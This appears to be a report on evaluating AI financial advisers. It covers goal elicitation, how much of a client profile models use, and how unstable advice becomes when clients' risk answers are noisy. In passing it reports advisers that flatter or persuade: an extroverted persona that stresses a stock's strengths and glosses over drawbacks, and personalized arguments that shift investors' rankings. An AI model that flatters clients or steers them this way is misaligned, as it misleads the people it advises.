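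Helen answers that she needs $50,000 for a deposit on a flat in exactly two years, and that she has a separate emergency fund. Her two-year deadline and her wish for growth now apply to different parts of the money. If two-year government bonds pay 4 percent a year, she needs to put $50,000 ÷ 1.04², or about $46,200, into them today. She can put the other $13,800 in a stock fund and leave it there for ten years or more. If stocks halve, she loses $6,900 but still has the deposit.

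If the deposit is the full $60,000, splitting the money won't work. Bonds would give her about $64,900. A stock fund with an average annual return of 9 percent and a standard deviation of 16 percent would give her about $71,300 on average, but with more than a one-in-five chance of ending below $60,000. The adviser can't tell from her original sentence whether she'd rather give up some growth or risk delaying the purchase, and so should show her both outcomes and ask.

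Newer models often raise timing unprompted. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, had about 1,000 US adults write requests for financial advice, then gave those requests to GPT-5.2. Only 6 percent of the requests mentioned liquidity, or how easily the person could get at their money, but 84 percent of the replies did. One reply recommended index funds for money that the client could leave for at least five years, and savings accounts or government debt for money needed sooner. Helen could work out a sensible plan from that. But the model had to answer in a single message of up to 200 words, so the study doesn't test whether it would have asked her how much the flat costs.

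A model can also recognise a conflict without mentioning it. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models contradictory instructions, such as to write an email of exactly five sentences and also of at least ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually answered correctly when asked whether the instructions conflicted, but when simply given the task, it alerted the user in only 45 percent of cases. The older GPT-4o nearly always wrote the email without comment. Writing emails differs from planning investments, and both models are now out of date, but an auditor should test whether an adviser raises a conflict as well as whether it can detect one.

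Developers can build this step into the system. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes an adviser that separates hard rules, which exclude a portfolio, from soft preferences, which only count against it. The adviser also looks for highly ranked portfolios that break a rule the client has stated, and can ask her about them. Helen's deposit would be a hard rule and her wish for growth a soft preference.

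The researchers tested GUIDE on five types of simulated investor, with 75 portfolios to choose from. They measured regret, which is how far the recommended portfolio falls short of the best one by the client's own standards. Average regret fell from 0.278 after one question to 0.038 after five, more than 90 percent lower than two earlier methods after the same number of questions. However, the clients were played by a language model with fixed preferences. It was unlikely to confuse growth and value stocks, so the test probably left out much of what went wrong with human participants.

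More conversation doesn't necessarily help either. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had a model interview 46 adults for about an hour each, then asked another model to predict their choices in 25 dilemmas between competing values. It got 40.0 percent right with the full transcript and 39.2 percent with no information about the person. Follow-up questions tailored to the person did no better than four fixed ones. An audit found that in 85 percent of the errors, the transcript contained nothing to distinguish the person's choice from the alternatives.

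The dilemmas weren't financial, but the result suggests that an adviser should ask Helen about the actual trade-off. An adviser who learned only that she is ambitious and careful wouldn't know whether she'd delay buying the flat.

### The more popular adviser

In the persona comparison, participants ranked the stocks somewhat better with the conscientious adviser (0.26) than with the extroverted one (0.12). But they were significantly more willing, in the statistical sense, to use the extroverted adviser (5.46 out of 7, against 4.88).

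The other evidence for this preference is weaker. Satisfaction was higher with the extroverted adviser, at 5.58 against 5.27, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Emotional trust, which the questionnaire described as feeling content about relying on the adviser, differed significantly only among people whose interviews had both succeeded. The study included 28 such comparisons, so one or two would look significant by chance. With 31 participants, the gap in advice quality could also be due to chance. The experiment therefore suggests, but does not prove, that people may prefer a worse adviser.

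One plausible explanation is that leaving out bad news may make an adviser more pleasant but less useful. The extroverted adviser used more positive words, while the conscientious one used more negative and uncertain ones. Takayanagi and colleagues read the conversations and found that the extroverted adviser stressed a stock's strengths and overlooked serious drawbacks. Seven of the 31 participants described the extroverted adviser as clear, assertive and cheerful, and the conscientious one as analytical but less confident.

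The comparison between advisers with and without the client profile is another reason not to rely on ratings. For understanding their needs, participants rated the adviser that saw their profile 5.72 and the one that didn't 5.76. Both advisers had interviewed the participants first, which may be why they felt understood. Only the rating for the financial information provided was clearly higher for the adviser with the profile.

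Experiments with newer models have found similar gaps between ratings and decisions. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 US investors rank three comparable drug stocks, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. The researchers rotated which ranking the model defended, regardless of the client. In half the conversations, the model tied its arguments to facts such as the person's job, income and household. This personalization raised the share who changed their ranking from 35 to 59 percent and moved people closer to the model's ranking. It had no detectable effect on how much they trusted the model or how correct they thought it was. However, they reported feeling more influenced, so people's sense of being influenced may be a better warning sign than their trust.

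Trust can also change when the advice stays the same. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, showed 285 people advice with the same facts, figures and recommendations in different styles. They trusted advice written like a professional planner's more than advice written like an AI assistant's. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), an experiment on charitable giving, participants rated more sycophantic advisers as less manipulative.

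However, a friendly manner doesn't always persuade people. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people discussed a fictional flood-defence budget with an assistant that argued against the experts. Adding only praise and emojis made the assistant less persuasive and had no detectable effect on how many people followed its advice. The preference for the extroverted adviser may depend on that persona or on the small model behind it.

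High satisfaction is therefore poor evidence of loyalty, and a provider has a financial reason to pursue it, since clients who want to use the adviser again are worth money. If a company kept whichever persona its customers were more willing to use, it would choose the extroverted adviser, even if nobody there intended to give worse advice. So Feng and colleagues' proposed ban on engagement metrics would have to cover satisfaction scores too.

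## Whether advice uses the whole client profile

An adviser can interview a client well, record her answers accurately and then ignore most of them. Takayanagi and colleagues compared advisers with and without the client profile, but this doesn't show which parts of the profile the advisers used.

In *One Size Fits None*, Jillian Ross and Andrew Lo of MIT studied which details of a client's profile changed the portfolio that language models recommended. They gave the models complete profiles, so the results didn't depend on an interview.

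### A thousand invented clients

Ross and Lo generated 1,000 client profiles, each with the client's age, income, savings, debts, family situation, education, investment experience, risk tolerance and investment timeline. Many of these traits are correlated among real people. Older clients tend to have more savings, for example, so it's hard to tell whether an adviser is responding to age or savings. Ross and Lo therefore used Latin hypercube sampling, which covers the full range of each trait while keeping the traits nearly unrelated. The correlations between age, income and savings were all below 0.07. Some of the clients are odd as a result, since a 25-year-old is about as likely to have several million dollars as a 70-year-old.

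Each model received one profile at a time, with the same menu of 20 products, from savings accounts and government bonds to stock funds and cryptocurrency. It had to choose products, assign them percentages totaling 100 and explain its choices. The four models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, and three sizes of its newer GPT-5.4. For the analysis, Ross and Lo grouped the products into seven asset classes.

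They then fitted a surrogate for each asset class, a simpler statistical model that predicts the language model's allocation from the client's traits. Ross and Lo tried ridge regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each trait, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They kept whichever predicted better for clients left out of the fitting.

A surrogate gives each trait an importance, and the researchers scaled these so that they add up to 1. If s₁ is the first trait's share, s₂ the second's and so on, then

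feature concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

Economists use the same sum, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure how much a few firms dominate a market. Five traits with 20 percent each give 5 × 0.2² = 0.20. One trait with 88 percent and four with 3 percent each give 0.88² + 4 × 0.03², or about 0.78. The maximum is 1, when a single trait has 100 percent.

Ross and Lo say a model shows "heuristic collapse" when the concentration is high and the surrogate also predicts well. If the surrogate predicts badly, its importances are weak evidence about the model.

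### What drove the portfolios

GPT-4o scored 0.78 for stocks, almost the same score as the lopsided example above, and its surrogate predicted well. Self-reported risk tolerance dominated, and the table shows its share of total importance with and without web search.

| Model | Stocks | Stocks, with search | Bonds | Bonds, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 62% | 58% | 54% |
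| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 63% | 39% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 51% | 52% | 43% |

Ross and Lo write that risk tolerance accounted for 57 to 88 percent of the predictive weight across most models. Their detailed results support that range for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Nano, but the other two models fall below it. Age and investment timeline generally came second, and income had very little weight. The full GPT-5.4 spread the weight more widely across the client profile than the other models did. For cash and savings, it relied most on the client's liquid assets (money she can access quickly), which seems sensible.

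A high concentration can be appropriate. GPT-4o also scored 0.70 for tax-advantaged accounts, where the biggest influence was whether the client had an education goal. The options included a 529 plan, a US account for college costs, which an adviser should recommend to people saving for college and hardly anyone else.

When web search was only available or encouraged, the model used it for fewer than 1 percent of clients, so Ross and Lo required it. Search cut GPT-4o's concentration by 65 percent for cash and by 45 percent for tax-advantaged accounts. For stocks they report a 16 percent increase, but this contradicts the table, where risk tolerance's share falls from 88 to 81 percent. Concentration can't exceed the largest share, which is 0.81 with search, but a 16 percent increase would raise it from 0.78 to about 0.90. A 16 percent decrease, to about 0.66, would fit the table almost perfectly,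 so the reported increase is probably a sign error.

Search also made different clients' portfolios more alike for all three GPT-5.4 models. For the full GPT-5.4, similarity rose from 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Ross and Lo suspect that the models chose the same current products. With search, GPT-5.4 depended slightly less on risk tolerance, but its advice also became less personal.

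### Human advisers use only part of it too

Human advisers set a low bar for using the whole client profile. Feng and colleagues cite Canadian evidence from a 2017 study by Foerster and colleagues, in which clients' recorded characteristics together explained only about 12 percent of the variation in how much they held in risky assets. *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in the same study, which adviser a client had explained one and a half times as much of the variation in portfolios as all those characteristics combined.

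Sales incentives and clients' choice of adviser can both influence real financial advice, so Rumpf and colleagues removed both in an experiment. They recruited 424 independent German advisers and 450 members of the public who had passed a short financial quiz. Each participant saw five invented clients, described by 14 characteristics, and recommended how much of each client's retirement savings to put into risky assets. Participants' pay did not depend on what they recommended.

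The professionals recommended about 5.3 percentage points more in risky assets for each step up a five-level scale of risk tolerance, or 21 points from bottom to top. They recommended 29 points less for clients over 65 than for otherwise similar clients under 35. They also recommended more risk to clients with higher incomes. But advisers who took more risk with their own money recommended more risk to others, even when they had no commission to earn.

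In a 2026 follow-up, Rumpf's group compared human advice with a language model's. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model responded to stated risk tolerance about three times as strongly as the humans did. Three times the professionals' 5.3 points per step would be about 16 points per step, or about 64 points from the lowest risk tolerance to the highest.

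Newer models behave similarly. Bakshi and colleagues described 100 real US households to seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and varied only the answer to a risk question on a scale from 0 to 10. Depending on the model, they recommended a stock share 48 to 72 percentage points higher when the answer was 10 than when it was 0.

The models don't clearly do worse than human advisers in this comparison. If two advisers give the same client different portfolios because their own tastes differ, at least one of them is not following her wishes. A model that relies on her stated risk tolerance is at least using something she said, though her answer may change from one occasion to the next.

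### When one trait should dominate

The simple portfolio formula from the start of this report uses only one fact about the client, her risk aversion, so software that followed it exactly would have a feature concentration of 1, the worst possible score.

Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, asked 32 models for portfolios for 64 investor profiles and judged the advice generally suitable, a more favourable verdict than Ross and Lo's. According to Ross and Lo, Fieberg and colleagues also found that risk tolerance dominated, and regarded this as broadly appropriate given portfolio theory. However, their profiles differed in risk preferences, home country, sustainability preferences, gender and investment experience, but not in age, income or investment timeline, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have used those three.

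Those traits matter because the simple formula leaves out future wages. Suppose two clients each have $100,000 in savings and a risk aversion of 4, for which the formula recommends 49 percent in stocks. One has retired. The other will earn wages worth another $100,000 in today's money, and her job is about as safe as a bond. If the formula is applied to her savings and future wages together, she should hold 49 percent of $200,000 in stocks, or $98,000, which is nearly all her savings. The retired client should hold only $49,000. A model that gave both the same portfolio would be wrong about at least one of them, even if each had described her risk tolerance perfectly.

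Ross and Lo make the related legal argument that suitability also depends on risk capacity, which a client's stated risk tolerance doesn't measure. They argue that no correct rule should depend almost entirely on one answer, without claiming to know the right portfolio for each client.

That argument is sound, but the importance figures are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because a trait can be decisive for a few clients and still have a low average importance. A hypothetical adviser might put 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent in stocks according to four equally common levels of risk tolerance, but keep everything in cash for the 2 clients in 100 who need all their money within a year. Risk tolerance would account for about 89 percent of the variation in this adviser's stock allocations, even though the adviser handles urgent needs perfectly. That is close to GPT-4o's 88 percent, though a random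 forest's importances aren't exactly shares of variation.

The same excuse doesn't apply to the investment timeline. About a quarter of Ross and Lo's clients had the shortest timeline, one to five years. If the imaginary adviser dropped the cash rule and instead halved the stock share for those clients, risk tolerance would account for only about 73 percent of the variation. GPT-4o probably adjusted less than that for short timelines, which is hard to defend.

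The menu of 20 products also gave the models no way to recommend paying off debt. Some clients had large debts, and a client with high-interest credit-card debt should usually pay it off before buying stocks.

A model also scores better on feature concentration when it uses traits it should ignore. Choukhmane and colleagues added gender labels at random to otherwise identical requests for advice. GPT-5.2 recommended more in diversified stock funds when the client was labeled a man. The label's effect accounted for about a third of the gap between the advice men and women received, and the rest came from differences in what they wrote. A model that starts using gender spreads importance over more traits, so its concentration falls and it appears more attentive to the client.

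Finally, the importances describe the surrogate, and two quite different procedures inside a language model could produce the same importances. They also depend on which surrogate fits best. For ridge regression, Ross and Lo use the size of each trait's coefficient. A trait with twice the coefficient of another gets twice the weight, although it explains four times as much variation when the traits are unrelated. Concentration can therefore differ between two asset classes partly because different surrogates fitted them best.

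A model's own explanation is not reliable evidence that its advice uses the whole client profile. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a working paper from the research institute SAFE, posed the same portfolio problem to leading models for 21 countries, in each country's own language. The explanations referred to local conditions, so a reviewer who read one might well conclude that the model had tailored its advice, but the advice was nearly uniform across countries. The models also failed to account for the household's balance sheet (what it owns and owes) when the question stated it.

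### Changing one answer

A more direct test is to change one answer, keep the rest of the profile the same and see whether the advice changes. Bakshi and colleagues' experiment with the 0-to-10 scale did this for risk tolerance. When clients gave the highest answer, the seven models' advice varied with age, averaging 85 percent in stocks for those under 40 and 55 percent for those aged 60 and over. At the lowest answer, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks to any of the 100 households, whatever their age or wealth.

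Ignoring the rest of the profile may be right in that last case. If a client refuses all financial risk, her youth or wealth doesn't entitle an adviser to overrule her, though he might explain what she is giving up. If a client is happy to take a lot of risk, her circumstances should still limit how much the adviser recommends. So an adviser may be right to use age for one client and disregard it for another, and a single average importance for age doesn't show this difference.

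Recent models seem to use the client's time horizon as well. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) had GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 choose between portfolios with 30, 60 and 90 percent in stocks for 1,000 invented clients. Risk tolerance and time horizon were the most important traits for all three models, and older clients got more cautious advice. Claude also responded to gender. The task was easier than a real conversation because there were only three options and each profile stated the time horizon outright.

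An auditor could apply the same method to Helen, who needs most of her savings for a deposit on a flat. The auditor would submit her profile twice, once with the deposit due in two years and once with it due in twenty. The two-year portfolio should hold far less in stocks. If the two portfolios are the same, the adviser has ignored the most important thing Helen told it, even if it questioned her skilfully.

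Feng and colleagues' intent-elicitation metric might not detect this, because the adviser could accurately record "$50,000 in two years" as a target and then recommend a portfolio that is likely to miss it. Ruth's adviser could likewise note that she needs $20,000 soon and move her pension anyway. The record of a thorough interview would then help him defend the advice.

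## Whether the same client gets the same advice twice

An auditor can change one answer in a client's profile to see how much the adviser relies on it. Real clients change their answers too, sometimes because their lives have changed and sometimes because they misread the question or were in a gloomy mood. An adviser should act on the first kind of change and disregard the second, but the two look the same on a questionnaire.

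Bakshi and colleagues measured how much this matters. Their 0-to-10 scale experiment was a side test in a larger October 2026 audit. The audit used answers from real people whom researchers had asked about risk twice.

### How often people change their answer

Most of the answers come from the Survey of Consumer Finances, in which the Federal Reserve asks US households about their money. In 2009 the Fed re-interviewed families from its 2007 survey because it lacked a full picture of how the recession had affected them (Bricker, Bucks and colleagues, 2011, *Surveying the Aftermath of the Storm*). Both surveys asked people which of four statements came closest to the financial risk they were willing to take. The statements ranged from taking substantial risks for substantial returns to taking no risk.

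Among the 3,712 households where the same person answered both times, 41 percent chose a different statement in 2009, though only 7.5 percent moved by two levels or more. The correlation between the two sets of answers, which measures the question's test-retest reliability, was 0.47. It would be 1 if the two sets lined up perfectly and 0 if they were unrelated.

The financial crisis came between the interviews, so some people had good reason to change their answers. PLANADVISER's *Recession Led to Changes in Retirement Planning* reports that more families refused all financial risk in 2009, except among those whose relative wealth had grown most. But the average answer moved by only about a tenth of a level, so a general shift in mood can't explain most of the changes. People also change their answers when there is no crisis. In a Swiss and German study, 171 people rated their willingness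 to take financial risks from 0 to 10, then rated it again six months later. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.57, and 36 percent of people changed theirs by two points or more.

Those figures are fairly ordinary. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled data on risk-taking from more than 579,000 people. Questions about willingness to take risks had an average reliability of 0.61, and people's answers agreed less as the time between the two occasions grew. Tasks such as lottery games, which record what people choose instead of what they say about themselves, had a reliability of only 0.25.

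It's hard to say how many of the changes are real. Sahm (2007), in *How Much Does Risk Tolerance Change?*, studied about 12,000 Americans aged 45 to 70 who chose between imaginary jobs. One job guaranteed their current income for life, and the other might double it or cut it by a fraction such as a third. Nearly half of those who answered more than once gave a different response the next time. Losing a job or falling seriously ill had little effect on the answers, although people accepted somewhat more risk when the economy was doing well. However, Sahm models every change as error unless the recorded circumstances explain it. If someone became more cautious after a friend lost a house, that change would count as error.

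### Eight hundred households, two answers each

Bakshi and colleagues drew 800 households from the Fed's survey and wrote a client profile for each, with age, education, income, net worth and financial assets. Their sample prompt describes a 46-year-old with a high school diploma, an income of $43,000 and $37,000 in savings and investments. Each profile had two versions, identical except that one gave the person's 2007 answer to the risk question and the other the 2009 answer. The researchers gave both versions to seven models from five companies, which replied with only the percentage to hold in stocks. They also sent the prompts for the first 200 households a second time, unchanged, to see how much the advice varied by chance.

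The table shows the average change in the recommended stock share, in percentage points.

| Model | All households | Households whose answer changed | Same prompt twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
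| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

The same person's two answers therefore led to recommendations that differed by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, and by 24 to 35 points when the answer had changed. Chance accounts for little of this, since repeating a prompt moved the advice by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. For most of the models, moving one level on the risk question changed the recommendation by about 27 points. If the 46-year-old ticked the neighbouring box, about $10,000 of her $37,000 would move into or out of stocks.

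Advice was least stable for younger clients, changing by an average of 20 points for those under 40, compared with 10 points for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models reacted more strongly to those changes because they limited how much stock they recommended to older clients, whatever those clients said. Poorer households also saw larger changes than richer ones, but most of that gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for age, income and education.

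Nay proposed telling a model to act as the client's fiduciary. Bakshi and colleagues tried a version of this on the first 100 households, using a standing instruction that the adviser was a fiduciary and must act in the client's best interest. The instruction had little effect. Claude Sonnet 5.5's average change rose from 11.8 to 13.4 points, GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from 16.6 to 15.6, and the other five models moved by a point or less. This isn't a very fair test of Nay's idea, because the instruction told the models nothing new about the client and they had to reply with a number, so even a conscientious adviser couldn't have asked the client whether she meant what she said. But a provider shouldn't expect steadier advice from adding such an instruction to its prompt.

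The audit also exposes a weakness in testing advisers on invented clients, as Ross and Lo did. An invented client's risk answer is correct by definition, so an adviser that reacts strongly to it looks attentive. The same reaction makes its advice unstable for real people, whose answers can change when they are asked again. Testing only for stability would also be misleading, because an adviser that told everyone to hold 50 percent in stocks would pass. Bakshi and colleagues therefore also divide the average change by the standard deviation of advice across clients. The result was between 0.43 and 0.52, so asking the same person again moved the advice about half as much as a client's advice typically differs from the average.

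### How much an unreliable answer should count

If an answer is partly noise, an adviser should react to it less than to one without noise. Classical test theory, developed for educational and psychological tests, gives a formula for how much less.

If each answer is the client's true attitude plus random noise, and the noise is independent on each occasion, only the attitude makes a client's two answers agree. The reliability of 0.47 is then the attitude's share of the variance in answers, and the other 0.53 is noise.

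The client's age, income and other facts predict 0.21 of the variance in answers. Facts can't predict random noise, so all of that 0.21 belongs to the attitude. Taking it out leaves 0.79, of which 0.26 is attitude that the facts don't predict and 0.53 is noise. When a client's answer differs from what her facts predict, the adviser should therefore believe only 0.26 ÷ 0.79 of the difference. In general,

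weight on the answer = (reliability − share predicted by facts) ÷ (1 − share predicted by facts)

which here is (0.47 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21) = 0.33.

For example, the 46-year-old's facts might predict an answer of 2 on the four-level scale. If she chooses 3, the best estimate of her attitude is 2.33. A model that raises the stock allocation by 27 percentage points per level should then raise it by only 9.

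This calculation assumes that the noise is unrelated to the client's attitude and to the other facts about her, and that the model's recommendation rises linearly with her answer. It also treats every difference between the 2007 and 2009 answers as noise, which is doubtful given the crisis. Finally, it assumes that the model doesn't already discount the answer. If it does, the formula discounts the answer twice.

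Bakshi and colleagues tested that last assumption by telling the models that answers to this question are very reliable. A model that had been discounting properly would have reacted to an answer about a third as strongly without this note as with it. Without the note, five models reacted almost exactly as strongly as with it, Claude Haiku 5.5 reacted 89 percent as strongly, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reacted 77 percent as strongly. If the reaction with the note is taken as undiscounted, the seven models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as the formula would. But a model might have ignored the note and kept discounting, which would make these figures too high.

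They also depend on how much of the change was real. With a reliability of 0.57, as in the six-month study, the models moved their advice 1.8 to 2.4 times as much as they should have. At 0.8, which is higher than any result the researchers know of for a single risk question, six models still overreacted by 30 to 50 percent, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 was about right. So most of these models probably rely too heavily on the answer, but the exact factor is uncertain.

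Asking several questions would reduce the discount. If an adviser averaged the answers to three equally good questions with independent errors, the noise would fall from 0.53 to about 0.18, and the weight would rise from 0.33 to 0.26 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.6. A larger set of measures can do better still. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that a score combining 39 measures had a six-month reliability of 0.85, but few clients would complete that many to open an account.

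### Warning the model or asking the client

The simplest remedy is to tell the model about the problem in the prompt. Bakshi and colleagues added a line saying that answers to the risk question aren't very reliable and that about 4 in 10 people choose a different statement a couple of years later. This reduced the average change by 4 to 9 points for six of the seven models.

The warning also changed the advice. The average recommended stock share rose from 4 to 22 percent for clients who had refused all financial risk, and fell by 6 to 8 percentage points for those at the two highest levels of risk tolerance. The models relied more on the client's age and moved everyone towards a generic middle portfolio. The provider would have made its advice look steadier partly by giving less weight to what clients said.

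Adding three questions about everyday investments, such as how likely the client would be to put 10 percent of her income into a growth fund, didn't solve the problem either. The advice each client received varied less from one occasion to the next, but the advice given to different clients also became more alike, by about the same amount. These questions were about particular products, so a proper set of questions about the same attitude might still work.

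The researchers then tested having the adviser ask about a changed answer, as a good human adviser probably would. The profiles of 200 households showed the 2007 answer as the client's previous one. In some conversations, the client's current answer was the same. In others, it was one level away, and the adviser asked whether the change was deliberate, a misunderstanding or a sign of uncertainty. The client gave a scripted reply, saying either that she had picked the wrong statement or that she had changed her mind.

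A good adviser should ignore the mistake and follow the change of mind. The table shows how many percentage points the recommended stock share moved, averaged across the seven models.

| What the adviser does | Movement after a mistaken answer | Movement after a deliberate change |
|---|---|---|
| Advises at once | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| Advises after the warning about noise | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| Asks the clarifying question | 1.9 | 36.8 |

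The warning roughly halved the shift in advice after both mistakes and deliberate changes, because it didn't identify which clients had made a mistake. Asking the client the question removed nearly all of the shift after a mistake and none of the shift after a deliberate change. Putting the same question and reply into a single prompt worked about as well, so the benefit came from the client's explanation rather than from having a conversation.

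This was about as easy as such a test can be. The researchers supplied the question, so the result doesn't show whether the models would have asked it unprompted. The clients also replied in plain terms, for instance that they had misunderstood the statements and that their preference hadn't changed. The question let clients say they were unsure, which may be the most common reply from real people, but none of the scripted clients did. A new client also has no previous answer to compare with.

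Regulators already expect something similar from robo-advisers. In 2017, according to The National Law Review, SEC staff suggested that firms consider whether they had taken steps to address inconsistent client answers. InvestmentNews' *SEC provides robo-adviser guidance* reports that the staff suggested pop-up boxes for answers that conflict with earlier ones. *Robo-advising* cites a Singapore proposal from the same year that would have firms resolve inconsistencies by asking more questions or contacting the client. A language-model adviser could resolve them in the conversation if its developer gives it access to the client's earlier answers.

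### How often to ask again

An adviser that questions a client often will notice sooner when her attitude changes, but it will also question her more often just after a bad week in the markets. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) models this trade-off mathematically.

In their model, the client's true risk aversion changes with age, the economy and personal events. The robo-adviser can allow for age and the economy by itself, but learns about personal events only when it asks. Her answer isn't quite accurate, because it depends on how the stock market has done since the last time:

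stated risk aversion = true risk aversion × e^(−β × average monthly surprise)

The surprise is the market's return minus its expected return, and β measures how strongly that surprise affects the client's stated risk aversion. Suppose β is 4 and her true risk aversion is also 4. Under the simple portfolio formula, she should hold 49 percent in stocks. If the adviser asks about her risk aversion every month, and the market has just done 10 points worse than expected, her stated risk aversion will be about 6 and the adviser will recommend 33 percent in stocks. If it asks every three months and returns in the other two months matched expectations, the average surprise is −3.3 points. Her stated risk aversion will be about 4.6, and the adviser will recommend 43 percent.

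Asking less often therefore reduces the bias but makes the information staler. Capponi and colleagues measure the combined error as the average percentage by which the adviser misjudges the client's risk tolerance, and derive an approximation to it. If the adviser asks every n months,

average error ≈ 0.8 × [(1 − q) × b + q × √(b² + s²)]

Here b is the typical size of the market bias, which shrinks in proportion to √n, and s is the typical size of a personal change. The probability that such a change has happened since the last answer is q, the monthly chance of a change multiplied by the average age of the answer, (n − 1)/2 months. The adviser's error always includes the bias, and it also includes the personal change if one has happened.

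In the illustrative figures, a personal change has a 5 percent chance each month and can easily halve the client's risk aversion. For a client whose sensitivity to the market, β, is 4, the error is about 18 percent whether the adviser asks every month or once a year. It is lowest, at 12 percent, when the adviser asks every four months. For a client with a β of 1, the best interval is about two months.

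Some companies already discourage clients from changing their risk scores often. Capponi and colleagues quote a Wealthfront policy that allowed clients to change their score once a month and encouraged anyone who attempted more than three changes in a year to try another investment manager.

The model's recommended interval is less useful than the trade-off it describes, because nobody knows how often clients' attitudes change. If personal changes were only a fifth as common, the best interval in the example would lengthen from four months to nearly a year. Sahm found that major life events had little effect on people's answers, which suggests that such changes may be rare, at least among older adults.

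But losing a job can reduce a client's risk capacity without changing her willingness to take risks. The adviser should therefore also ask about her circumstances when she changes jobs or retires, even outside the regular schedule. A fall in the market is a poor reason to ask about her willingness to take risks, since Capponi and colleagues expect the bias to be worse when market events prompt the question.

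They expect random noise in the answers to be another reason to ask less often. That may be right for their robo-adviser, which acts only on the latest answer. But an adviser that averaged the client's last few answers would often gain from asking more often, because random errors partly cancel out. Bakshi and colleagues recommend such averages for returning clients, though an average will be slow to reflect a real change unless the adviser also asks about such changes.

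Another way to gather more answers is to have the client react to proposals. *PreFER* (Wang and Wong, 2026) describes a robo-adviser that proposes one investment at a time, perhaps as a set of possible gains and losses with their probabilities. The client scores each proposal, and the software uses the score to adjust its estimate of her risk aversion and choose the next one. Wang and Wong prove that, for one standard type of preferences, the chance of proposing something she finds acceptable approaches certainty as the rounds continue, even if her scores contain errors. They haven't shown that real clients would have the patience for enough rounds. Scores given in one sitting might also all be too cautious if the market had crashed that morning.

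### When a correction overrides the client

The 46-year-old with $37,000 says she isn't willing to take any financial risk. An adviser that follows her answer puts 4 percent of her money in stocks, and one that treats it as noisy puts in 22 percent. If stock prices halve, she loses about $700 with the first adviser and $4,100 with the second.

The larger share may well be right for her if her answer was a slip, but if she meant it, the adviser has overruled her. Bakshi and colleagues point out that a single answer isn't enough to tell which happened.

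They object that the warning pulled clients towards a generic middle portfolio, rather than towards what their own facts predict, as the formula would. That's a fair criticism, but the formula would overrule cautious clients too. Suppose this client's facts predict an answer three-quarters of a level bolder than the one she gave. The formula gives the facts two-thirds of the weight, so it places her attitude half a level above her answer. At 27 points a level, she'd get about 14 points more in stocks than she asked for. This might reduce the average error across thousands of clients, but the adviser owes its duty to each of them, and "people like you usually accept more risk" is a weak reason to override what one of them said.

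Lowering a client's risk is easier to justify because the adviser can point to the client's risk capacity without doubting that she meant what she said.

Capponi and colleagues consider an adviser that goes further and deliberately acts against the client's wishes. Many investors want fewer stocks in a recession, although that is when stocks have historically offered the best average return for their risk. In a ten-year simulation that began with 60 percent in stocks, cutting that share by three-tenths during recessions produced an average total return of 74 percent. Leaving the share unchanged produced 88 percent, and raising it by three-tenths produced 104 percent, with larger swings in value. The simulation assumes that expected returns are higher in recessions and that the adviser can tell when one has begun.

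Capponi and colleagues model two reasons for a client's caution. They define the effect of recent returns on her answer as a bias, so correcting it brings the portfolio closer to what she wants. They treat her greater risk aversion in a recession as part of her true preferences, so an adviser that invests against it is pursuing a better return instead of her goals. In practice the adviser hears only that she wants to sell, not why. As a middle course, they suggest encouraging her to keep the same mix and showing her figures like these, so that if she still decides to sell, she knows what it could cost her.

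Asking the client to explain her answer would also help. In *How people know their risk preference*, more than 3,000 people answered one question about risk and then explained their answer. They mostly described things they had done or lived through, and other people who read these accounts drew similar conclusions about how much risk each person would take. A client who says her parents lost their savings in a crash has given the adviser good evidence that her caution is real. If a client's explanation shows that she misunderstood the question, for example by thinking it was about lottery tickets, the adviser should ask it again.

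If the client confirms that she wants no risk, the adviser can explain what inflation may do to her savings and then respect her decision. If she doesn't know, it can show her both portfolios in dollars and let her choose. A developer that still wants to give clients' answers less weight should do so in a separate step that an auditor can inspect, as Bakshi and colleagues advise, and be ready to explain that step to the client.

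Such corrections also deserve suspicion because they can increase the provider's income. If the provider earns half a percentage point a year on stock funds, moving a cautious client with $100,000 from 4 to 22 percent in stocks brings in another $90 a year. The provider could defend the move with respectable statistics about unreliable answers, and an auditor who measured only how consistent the advice was would give the provider a better score.

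## Schwab's robo-adviser and the cost of holding cash

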